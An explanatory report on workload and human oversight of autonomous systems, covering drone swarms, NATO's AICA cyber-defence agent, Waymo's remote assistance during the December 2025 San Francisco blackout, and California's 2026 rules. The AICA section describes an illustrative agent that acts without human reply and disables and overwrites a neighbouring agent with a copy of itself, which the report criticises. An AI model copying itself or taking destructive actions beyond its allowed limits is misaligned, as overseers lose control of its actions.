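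The evidence on results is limited. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no mission scores and do not compare performance during overload with performance at other times. The commanders also knew the software well enough to repair a display fault in the middle of a shift. According to Steinquest, the next step was to train a soldier to run the swarm and assess it.

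The low average is only partly reassuring, because a small share of time in overload can be concentrated in the few minutes when something has gone wrong, as with the monthly alarm figures at the Toledo refinery. In OFFSET, overload in those minutes usually did little harm, because the weapons were simulated and a drone without instructions could fly back and land. The study is good evidence that an expert with a support team can direct roughly 100 largely autonomous robots, real and simulated, on reconnaissance. It is much weaker evidence about how a newly trained soldier would perform, or about robots whose mistakes could kill someone.

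The Pentagon is still working towards letting one operator command a mixed drone fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays an announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software programme that began with an industry challenge in January 2026. An official involved says it will "cut operator workload", but the article gives no measurements.

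### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The number of active robots at Fort Campbell could fall sharply within minutes as simulated enemies disabled them, then rise again once the medic had revived them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested whether such changes alone affect workload in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). In two online studies, people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

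The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which stayed the same size or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the size had stayed the same, people generally rated their workload the same or lower after an increase and the same or higher after a decrease. Twelve drones, for example, tended to feel harder to watch after 14 than after 10. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk.

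The second study had 18 participants and used swarms of 8 to 24 drones, which grew or shrank by up to 16 drones at a time. The workload pattern still appeared with changes of four drones but had disappeared by eight. With changes of eight, adding drones made people less accurate, while removing drones made them more accurate. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change "shocks" people into a mental reset, and they advise adding robots gradually and removing them in larger groups.

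The data do not fully support that advice. The researchers had predicted that larger changes would move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. They proposed the reset to explain this result but did not test it separately. Participants also gave no commands, and the largest swarm had 24 drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of the monitoring in practice, which leaves operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. At Fort Campbell, those activities tended to raise the commanders' workload.

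### Command by intent and the urge to interrupt

With a tactic, the commander specifies what robots should do at a particular place. Under command by intent, the commander instead sets the goal, the priorities and the limits, and subordinates decide how to reach the goal. For example, a commander might give the robots 20 minutes to map every entrance to a block and forbid drones to enter any building. If a route is blocked or a drone fails, the robots can change their plan within those limits without sending the commander a request. The number of requests then depends more on how often the instructions fail to cover a situation than on how many robots there are.

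Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, expect people to find it "difficult and infuriating" to provide the formal and specific goals that machines need. Human commanders tend to be vague about what they want and leave many assumptions unspoken. Experienced soldiers can often fill the gaps, but if the commander in the example forgets to say whether drones may look through windows, the robots must either ask or guess.

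Even clear instructions will not lower the load if the commander keeps checking on the robots. Suppose 20 groups of robots each send one request an hour, and each answer takes a minute, so requests take up a third of the commander's time. If the commander also checks on every group for 30 seconds every ten minutes, the checks alone take up the whole hour, and the total comes to 133% of the time available. The commander would have no time to spare even if better automation removed every request.

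In simulations run by DARPA and the Army, soldiers kept interrupting their robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* describes the programme, SESU, which gave a simulated company of 200 to 300 soldiers large numbers of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. An expert on the programme said that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". Waiting for approval slowed the robots down, and constant direction limited them to tactics that people had already thought of. The article does not include a count of the interruptions or of how many were mistaken.

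That omission matters because some interruptions are justified. The simulated robots could recognise targets in a way that the same expert said AI could not yet match in the real world. OFFSET's printed codes also made recognition easy. The Patriot shootdowns happened after the Army had taught crews to trust software that sometimes misidentified aircraft. The CCAST commander had a good reason to stop relying on the dispatcher. Telling the commander to trust it more would have been dangerous, and the remedy was to make the software keep real and simulated drones separate.

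Kott and Alberts note that military organisations want to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, which requires trust, and ask how this can apply to machines that people struggle to understand. One answer is to delegate one type of decision at a time, as evidence builds up that the machines handle it well. Doctrine can then set out when a commander should wait, for example by giving a blocked drone two minutes to find a new route unless people are at risk. Such a rule might have spared the commander some work on 16 November, when the presence of visitors encouraged early intervention.

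Decisions to use force are the hardest to delegate. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, expects direct control of intelligent battlefield machines to become impossible, or to shrink to decisions about specific destructive actions. If people made only those decisions, most requests to operators would disappear, but each remaining request would need careful thought. It would also need a connection good enough to send a clear picture of the target, and an enemy will try to jam that connection. A robot that needs permission to fire cannot fire while it is cut off, so its instructions must also cover what to do instead.

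## NATO's design for cyber-defence agents that rarely contact a person

Jamming can cut a military vehicle's computers off from the specialists who would repair them after a cyberattack. From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group, IST-152, designed software that could defend such computers by itself. Its Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) stays on the vehicle, searches for hostile software that has already got in, and handles most incidents without contacting a person.

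### Why the group wanted an agent that works alone

In conventional cyber defence, sensors send data to a centre where analysts diagnose the attack and repair the damage remotely. Kott, Théron and colleagues expect this approach to fail often on a battlefield (*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, 2019). The enemy may jam the link, or a military vehicle may have to keep radio silence. The crew, if there is one, rarely has the skills or time to take over from the analysts. Théron and Kott add that the speed, scale and complexity of attacks will probably overwhelm the people who monitor them (*When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, 2019).

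The load formula shows how quickly this could happen. If 50 vehicles each report four suspicious events an hour, and an analyst needs three minutes for each event, the reports would keep ten analysts fully busy. If the agents settle 95% of the events themselves, a single analyst is busy half the time. But if one piece of malware strikes all 50 vehicles at once and every agent asks for help, the last vehicle waits almost two and a half hours for that analyst.

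A request can also reveal the agent to the malware, which will try to destroy it, and the malware may forge the reply. The agent may therefore have to stay silent even when the communications link works.

### When the agent decides and when it asks

The architecture has five main functions, and most of them can lead to a request.

| Function | What the agent does itself | When it may turn to others |
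|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects data and compares it with known patterns of trouble | It cannot tell what is happening |
| Planning and choosing actions | Predicts the effects of possible actions and picks a plan by its goals, speed and risk | The task is beyond its abilities or affects other agents' plans |
| Negotiation | Finds other agents, checks their identity and proposes a joint plan | They can accept, refuse or make a counter-proposal |
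| Action | Carries out the plan and checks each step and its effects | A step goes wrong and it cannot safely adjust |
| Learning | Updates its knowledge from the results | It needs examples of good behaviour |

Urgency determines how long the agent deliberates. If a routine check finds an altered system file while the vehicle is in combat, the agent takes one of the first plans available, such as restoring the file from a backup. If the vehicle is parked and the attack is familiar, the agent can plant a fake password file to find out who the attacker is.

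Kott and colleagues also describe an exchange between the agent and its control centre, which may be a person or another program. For example, if an application behaves suspiciously in a sandbox, an isolated area for testing software, the agent asks the centre whether to delete it. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, answers "will do" or "cannot do", acts, and reports the result. If no reply comes, the agent decides for itself, unlike Patriot's Weapon Safe feature, which held fire when the crew did not respond.

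*Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) lists contact with a human controller as one of three safety measures for exceptional cases. The others are a fail-safe mode and, as a last resort, self-destruction. The architecture leaves the fail-safe process to later research. Designing that process is hard because an agent that shuts itself down may leave the malware in control, whereas a robotaxi can stop at the roadside.

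### The 2017 plan for operators on limited links

The group held a workshop in Prague in October 2017. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report its seven-step research plan for people who supervise agents over links that carry little data or must stay quiet:

1. State the problem and the goals.
2. Choose a formal notation to describe the problem.
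3. Set a tactical context.
4. Decide how to manage people's attention when communication is limited.
5. Find a compact way to represent what operators and agents need to know.
6. Develop the agents and the operators' interface together.
7. Train both agents and operators, and revise the training as the design changes.

The fourth step treats attention as scarce and draws on cockpit design. Pilots save attention by anticipating events, following routines, preparing schemes for typical situations and delegating. The plan has four levels of cooperation based on these habits, and the current limits on radio emissions determine how much the agent does alone.

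| Level | The agent | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Acts at once, possibly without reporting | Knows the reflexes in advance but cannot override them |
| Supervised routine | Waits for an order, or follows a preset default if none can arrive | Knows the default and can override it if the link allows |
| Shared decision | Waits for outside information and has no default | Helps to supply what is missing |
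| Delegation | Reports that it cannot do a task and hands it over | Takes the task or gives it to another agent |

The supervised routine works best when an answer is late, because the operator knows before the mission what will happen if they don't reply. Reflexes save the operator the most attention but remove their veto, so they suit actions that are easy to reverse. A shared decision can leave the agent waiting indefinitely if the link is down. It also conflicts with the architecture's later rule that an agent decides for itself when nobody replies.

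The workshop report calls this model the most controversial part of the plan. Thales had tested an earlier version in a cockpit demonstrator, but using the model with cyber-defence agents was only a proposal. The case for training people and agents together is that they adapt to each other and may then behave in ways that tests of the agents alone would miss. The plan therefore recommends simulations and prototype tests long before the military's formal trials.

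### A suspected compromise on a robotic vehicle

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, describe a robotic vehicle that sends images and warnings to soldiers on foot. An enemy might plant malware to block its urgent messages. They also give a timeline for an agent on a battlefield device that has lost its link. Applied to the vehicle, it runs as follows, with times that are only illustrative:

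| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | The agent detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 seconds | It asks the control centre for instructions |
| 3 seconds | With no reply, it asks the agents on two nearby devices |
| 10 seconds | It stops waiting |
| 12 seconds | It diverts the malware's communications to a decoy system |
| 23 seconds | A late reply from one neighbour fails the signature check |
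| 28 seconds | It disables the neighbour's agent and replaces it with a copy of itself |

If the link worked, the centre might tell the agent to remove the malicious program. The agent would check whether the vehicle's radio depended on that program, confirm the order, carry it out and report back. But in the timeline, the agent waits less than three seconds for a reply before contacting its neighbours. Another program could reply in that time, but a person could barely read the question. An analyst could therefore influence the decision only if the agent were designed to wait longer.

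De Lucia and colleagues mention a variant that defers to an analyst when its confidence is low or moderate. The agent could also divert the suspicious traffic at once, which is easy to reverse, and let the analyst decide whether to delete the program. A slow answer would then do less harm, as with the search drone that tracks a possible victim while it waits for confirmation.

The last step of the timeline is harder to justify. A failed signature may mean the neighbour is compromised, but a damaged message or an enemy forgery could also cause one. An enemy who knew the rule might trick agents into overwriting healthy neighbours. The step also conflicts with the architecture, which allows destructive actions only on the agent's own computer.

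### The risk of acting and the cost of waiting

The NATO group accepts that an agent may break a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data. It argues that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. A simple formula expresses the choice. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the extra damage from waiting, and H the harm from acting on a healthy system. Acting at once is better when:

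p > H / (H + D)

If waiting for a human during a real attack would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the agent should act once the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. If acting on a false alarm would be nine times as harmful as waiting, for example because it would disable a moving vehicle, the threshold is 90%. The formula assumes that prompt action prevents the damage and that a later human answer would be correct.

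Someone has to set these values before the attack. The biggest lesson for General Eubank of US Army Cyber Command was that the command must decide how much risk to accept from agents (Breaking Defense, 2026).

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm false alarms can do. The experiment tested small trained agents, not large language models, on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in while simulated employees worked. Defenders could shut a machine down or isolate it. Their score added penalties for compromised machines and for these disruptions, so lower is better.

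| Defender | Attacker on a direct path | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent with fixed rules | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker on a direct path, doing nothing led to smaller losses than using any of the agents, which kept disabling machines because of false alerts. Including false alerts in training more than halved the agents' losses, but they were still larger than those from doing nothing. The human operators avoided false alerts best, but there were only five of them, three facing one attacker and two facing the other.

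This result limits Kott's argument that live human intervention is unlikely to help. He compares it to a passenger seizing the wheel of a self-driving car, and says that cyber defence is even less suited to people because there is so much information and events are so brief. The comparison works only if the agent is better at the task, and in this experiment the people were better. But they had two hours and only one network to watch, so the experiment does not show that they could judge an attack in 12 seconds or supervise 50 vehicles at once.

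### Rules of engagement and handover

The architecture's rules of engagement let the agent take destructive actions only on its own computer, and only after weighing the risks and benefits. It may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional, well-specified conditions. When the communications link allows, a controller can observe the agent, direct it and change its behaviour. For systems that can kill, the workshop report suggests giving a person the final decision or physically separating the weapons from anything the agent can reach.

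As with command by intent, people do most of their work before the agent starts running. Developers choose its goals, training data and tests. Kott proposes that supervisors then adjust the running agent's goals and limits at their own pace, without interrupting individual actions.

He also proposes a protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to a remote centre and back. The agent takes charge when malware cuts or fakes the link, and the centre steps in when malware defeats the agent. If both are working at once, a second protocol should stop them interfering with each other. The handover needs the most care when the link keeps dropping, because the centre might act on an old report and order a full reinstallation after the agent has already restored the damaged file. A safe handover would therefore need a record of the agent's actions and a rule for rejecting outdated orders.

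The rules for contacting a person, the four levels of cooperation and the handover protocol are proposals, and no operator experiments support them. The architecture lists the interface and working procedures for people among its research challenges. Its roadmap leaves human interaction to a third phase, about five years into development, although the workshop had advised developing the interface alongside the agents. In a 2022 NATO exercise in Tallinn, however, three of the six competing teams received a prototype agent to see how much it helped their operators.

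### What recent trials measured

*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reported that organisations were not yet using autonomous cyber-defence agents in practice. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that defensive agents were much more likely than offensive ones to keep a human checkpoint. Attackers can therefore automate more of their work while defenders still wait for approval. AI can also add to defenders' work. In a trial on government code, agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*.

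The clearest recent figures on analysts' time come from an office task, sorting suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that does this. The 167 analysts each judged 25 emails, some with the agent's help and some without. Bono calculated that if every email the agent judged harmless were hidden, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with an agent that made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions, including an agent that missed a fifth of the malicious emails. Most of the gain came from the shorter queue.

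When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without it. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the cleared emails. But because analysts missed fewer of these threats without the verdict, another option is to give them a sample of cleared emails without it. The study measured time and accuracy on one task, so it is weak evidence about an agent that disconnects machines during an attack.

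AICA's rules for contacting a person depend mainly on what the agent needs and whether its communication link works, not on how busy the operator is. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adding the operator's workload. In its example, a submarine technician handles weapons and nearby vessels while monitoring a network of almost 1,000 devices. Software estimates the crew's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked vessels, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high workload.

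As load rises, the software handles more minor alerts itself and shows the technician only the key step in the riskiest ones. If a link to shore is available, it can send difficult cases to specialists there. The software lowers its threshold for raising an alert when outside connections are active, because they give an attacker a way in. It keeps a record of every alert it handles alone and regularly makes the technician review a sample. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested their central hypothesis, that such data can predict when people will review alerts less well.

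## Waymo's remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout, and California's rules

Waymo's driverless taxis routinely ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waited for answers at dark traffic lights, and a few held up emergency crews. Waymo has since changed when its cars send requests. California adopted new rules for remote staff in April 2026, but they let each company decide how many people it needs.

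### How a robotaxi gets advice

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a request to a pool of remote agents. The request goes to a free agent certified for that type of question, who reviews the situation and sends back information or a suggested path. The car's software decides whether to use it. The agent then returns to the pool, and nobody watches a particular car between requests.

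Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) contrasts remote assistance with remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A remote driver can handle only one car at a time and needs an almost instant connection. When an agent only gives advice, a delay of a second or two matters little because the car avoids collisions by itself. The agent can also help many cars in an hour, but many cars then depend on the same few people.

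Aurora and Waymo were two of seven companies that wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the advice that Aurora's driverless trucks receive to what a dispatcher tells a human driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars receive advice within "a matter of seconds" on average and usually resolve the question themselves before an agent answers.

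In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based only in the United States handles collisions, police and other complex events.

### What happened on 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

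Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, described the failure to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Jain said that early in the outage, cars crossed dark junctions with few problems. As the blackout continued into the evening, they encountered more dark signals and sent more requests for remote assistance. Responses slowed, and some cars waited at junctions until they received an answer.

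Waymo calls these requests confirmation checks, but they are in effect requests for permission, because the car waits at the junction until somebody answers. Each late answer therefore kept a car in the road, even though the cars could often have crossed safely without help. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo kept the service running at first because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. Once Waymo decided to suspend service, it told the cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to depots in waves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that service resumed a day later.

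Meanwhile, city staff struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

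### What the count of 1,500 stalled robotaxis means

SFCTA's summary of the hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost certainly the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's data for the state's Public Utilities Commission listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 pm. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each counted stop lasted at least two minutes. The total therefore leaves out shorter stops and counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one.

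The figure took months to become public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo was still withholding it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose it at an administrative hearing.

Official accounts also disagree about how the stops ended. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. That cannot be true of every car if people had to retrieve 63 of them. Waymo told Fortune (2025) only that most active trips were completed before the cars returned to depots or pulled over.

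The 63 retrievals equal about 4% of the stops, so most cars seem to have moved again without anyone going to fetch them. One would expect this if most were waiting for late answers and few had broken down. Waymo names the outage and the dark signals as the main causes of the city's gridlock and says its own delays contributed, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the gridlock the stopped cars caused.

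### A worked example of requests that surge together

How close Waymo was to overload depends on the number of requests per car and the time per answer, as well as the number of agents and cars. Waymo has not disclosed the first two, so the following example applies the load formula to its 70 agents and 3,000 cars with invented values for requests per car and time per answer.

If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If every car sends one request per hour of driving, 50 requests arrive each minute and take up about 36% of the agents' time.

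Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving. At first, they send 200 requests a minute and the other 2,000 cars send 33. The load rises to 167% of capacity, and at this rate the backlog grows by more than 90 cars a minute.

It does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends nothing new. If T is the response time in minutes, including the answer itself, each car in the blackout sends one request every 5 + T minutes. Each of the others sends one every 60 + T minutes. The backlog stops growing when requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

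1,000 / (5 + T) + 2,000 / (60 + T) = 140

Solving for the response time gives about 4.2 minutes. A car in the blackout then drives for five minutes and waits 4.2 minutes for a response, so about 46% of those cars are stopped at any moment. The overload limits itself only because hundreds of cars stop in the road and send no new requests while they wait. In an alarm flood at a process plant, new alarms keep arriving however far behind the operator is.

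The table compares two ways to remove the backlog:

| Requests from each car in the blackout | Agents on duty | Response time | Share of those cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 5 minutes of driving | 70 | 4.2 minutes | 46% |
| After every 15 minutes of driving | 70 | about 30 seconds | 3% |
| After every 5 minutes of driving | 108 | at least 30 seconds | at least 9% |

Cutting requests to one every 15 minutes reduces the load to about 70%, so most cars get an answer almost immediately. Handling the load by adding staff alone would take at least 108 agents, over 50% more than Waymo had on duty. Even then, the agents would have no spare capacity for requests that arrive in clusters, and cars would still make three times as many stops.

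A third way to prevent overload is to take cars off the road. If each car in the blackout keeps sending a request every five minutes, 70 agents can serve about 590 cars without a backlog. Parking about 400 of the 1,000 cars early would let the agents keep the rest moving.

The example assumes every agent can answer every question. It also leaves out that a car stuck at a junction can block others behind it, which may then send their own requests. A real surge could therefore be worse than the equation predicts.

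### Gaps in the public account

Waymo's published figures alone do not explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings over the 11 hours from noon to 11 pm average fewer than 11 a minute. Even if half of them fell within a single hour and every one led to a request, agents would receive about 58 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute.

Several things could account for the difference. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, because it is hard to judge a crowded junction with no working signals. Cars may have sent several requests at the same junction, or more requests because of the traffic around them. Fewer than 70 agents may have been on duty in December, and perhaps only some held the certificate for this type of request. Each cause needs a different remedy. More certified agents would help if too few were certified to answer these requests,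 but would help less if each car kept repeating the same one.

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would have more capacity. At the time of the outage, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the company had acknowledged the long stops but had not explained them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The slow decision to pause the service and the unanswered phone calls support his view. But the rule that led cars to request confirmation was part of the system's design, and Waymo had kept it while the fleet grew. Unnecessary requests that matter little when ten cars send them can fill the queue when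 hundreds of cars do so in the same hour.

### How far Waymo's remedies would help

Waymo's main remedy is to tell the whole fleet about an outage. Jain said the company can now do this, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". One decision at headquarters then replaces thousands of separate answers, much as one command could direct many robots in the OFFSET exercises. In the worked example, this would help more than any realistic increase in staff.

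If somebody marks the wrong area in a shared outage message or withdraws it too early, many cars will make the same mistake. Police officers also directed traffic by hand at some dark junctions during the blackout, and a car that relied only on the outage message might wrongly treat these as four-way stops. Waymo's cars therefore still need to request help at unusual junctions, even if they stop doing so at ordinary ones.

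Waymo is also revising its rules for confirmation checks to suit its present scale. The revision applies even to failures that no outage message describes, such as a burst water main that closes several streets. Because it removes some chances for a person to catch an error, whether it is justified depends on how often agents told cars not to cross under the old rules, which Waymo has not published. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the checks added delay and little safety.

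SFCTA lists triage among the company's changes. Triage doesn't add capacity, but choosing which cars wait can still help a lot. In the worked example, the 2,000 cars outside the blackout also wait 4.2 minutes. If agents answered those cars first, they would respond to them in about 30 seconds, and the 1,000 cars inside would wait only about ten seconds longer than before. It might be better to put cars that block a fire station or an ambulance first. For that, the software needs data on which cars are in the way, and on 20 December Waymo was getting that information by telephone.

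More training for hotline dispatchers should improve how they handle the calls they answer, but it can't help callers who are still on hold. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers to first responders, so the two kinds of work seem to have drawn on the same people or the same attention. The city made only 31 calls, which a few dedicated staff could probably have answered promptly.

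Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked for a larger workforce that can expand in an emergency. Waymo said in its letter that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but did not specify how many or how quickly. An agent called in from home an hour after a blackout begins will miss the start of the backlog. Waymo could also stop accepting new trips as soon as response times rise, while letting current passengers finish their journeys. During the blackout, this would have reduced the load without stranding the riders the company wanted to protect.

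No one has published a test of any of these changes against an outage of the same size. Waymo could run one by replaying the day's requests in a simulator under the old and new rules and measuring how long cars wait.

### The school bus and the wrong answer

A quick answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This is illegal because children may be crossing.

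The case weakens all seven companies' claim to Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. It is less able to reject an answer about something it could not work out itself. If a car is unsure whether a bus is loading children and an agent tells it the way is clear, the car may have no independent evidence that the agent is mistaken. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem when they had nothing to check the software against.

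Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Both questions are reasonable, but the report contains no evidence that either factor caused the error. More agents would not necessarily have prevented it, although an agent under less pressure might have looked for longer. Waymo measures agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to look less carefully.

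A safer design would consider the harm each mistake could cause. Waiting too long behind a school bus delays a few drivers, but passing it may mean hitting a child. The software could keep the car stopped until the bus's stop sign folds away, whatever the agent answers, or require a second agent to agree before the car passes. At an ordinary dark signal, the better default is to proceed with care, because a waiting car blocks traffic and the software can already handle the crossing.

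### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey asked the companies for details of their training, working hours and fallbacks. The table summarises their written replies. Aurora runs trucks, and the others work mainly on passenger services or the technology for them.

| Company | Training | Shifts and fatigue | If help is late or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice and skill tests | 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row; staff can report fatigue without penalty | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
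| May Mobility | A course of several days, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | Just under seven hours of active work; ten-minute break for every 75 minutes | Not described |
| Motional | About 60 days, including closed-course practice | Hours not given; supervisors on site | The car comes to a controlled stop; field staff can go to it |
| Nuro | Structured qualification and continued monitoring | Hours not given; a fatigue management programme | The car comes to a safe state if it loses all connection |
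| Tesla | Classroom and driving practice, then simulated cases | About 7.5 hours of active work; at most five days in a row | Staff can drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months | Typically nine-hour shifts; tired agents can log out | The car finds a place to pull over if it loses contact |
| Zoox | Training to California's requirements, with more when tools or areas change | Hours not given; regular breaks | The car can pull over by itself; the company can reduce the number of robotaxis available |

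These are the companies' own descriptions, and they are hard to compare. A 12-hour shift with few requests might be less tiring than a seven-hour shift with constant ones, though long quiet periods can also reduce attention. Waymo's arrangement for breaks has a weakness in a surge, because when a tired agent logs out, the system reassigns the work to the other agents and increases their load.

Most of the fallbacks deal with a lost connection, but the problem Waymo described in the blackout was a queue of requests. A car can have a working connection to a centre where nobody is free to respond. Aurora's answer covers this case most clearly, because its truck should remain safe if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason". Pulling off a freeway is also a better fallback than stopping at a junction, but there may not be enough safe places if two hundred vehicles need to park on the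 same streets.

Zoox was the only company to describe a way of matching its fleet to its staff. It monitors how busy its remote workers are in real time, and if they become stretched, it can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis. Offering fewer robotaxis is a form of admission control, because it limits how many machines can send requests before the queue grows too long. Zoox did not say in its letter at what workload it takes these steps or whether it has ever had to.

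Every company refused to disclose how often its cars receive help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility wrote that they could be misleading because companies don't measure them the same way. Motional gave percentages but no totals. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. That suggests its cars have improved at getting around such obstacles, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down.

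Waymo has a fair argument that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of safety. Many of its requests need no answer, and a company could lower the count by making its cars less cautious. But without the request rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the agents' workload. At 30 seconds an answer, Waymo's 70 agents would be fully occupied if each of the 3,000 cars needed 2.8 answers an hour. The public can't tell whether normal operation is close to that point. Figures for the slowest answers during the busiest hour would be more useful than a yearly average, and would reveal less about how the cars work.

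Markey's office focuses heavily on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and a remote centre. Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. That difference of a tenth of a second could matter for remote driving, but it is trivial compared with the minutes some cars spent waiting in the blackout. Basing every agent in California would not have shortened those waits if no agent had been free.

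### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced its new regulations on 28 April 2026. It had started working on them in 2024, before the blackout, but several provisions are relevant to what went wrong. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the rules for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial services such as Waymo's.

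A remote assistant must hold a valid driving licence and be trained and assessed on each type of request before answering it. Companies must keep records of who is certified for what. People who drive cars remotely must meet stricter conditions, including having a permit and a clean record. The DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can continue to use agents in the Philippines. An earlier draft of the rules would have required remote staff to be in California, which SFCTA (2024) supported.

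From 1 July 2026, California requires companies to have an emergency telephone line for first responders, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. A person near a car must be able to reach remote staff through the car just as quickly. Whoever answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it or get it moved. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and that the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

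A 53-minute wait on hold would clearly have violated the rule. But the rule covers only calls from people, so a company that moved agents to the telephones to comply would answer requests from its cars even more slowly. An order to leave an area could also slow these responses during a blackout, since each car has to cross more dark junctions on its way out.

Companies must file monthly immobilisation reports on driverless cars that became stuck in a traffic lane. The reports must include when and where each car became stuck, how long it stayed there, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. The exact times and places would let officials see a surge that a monthly total might not show.

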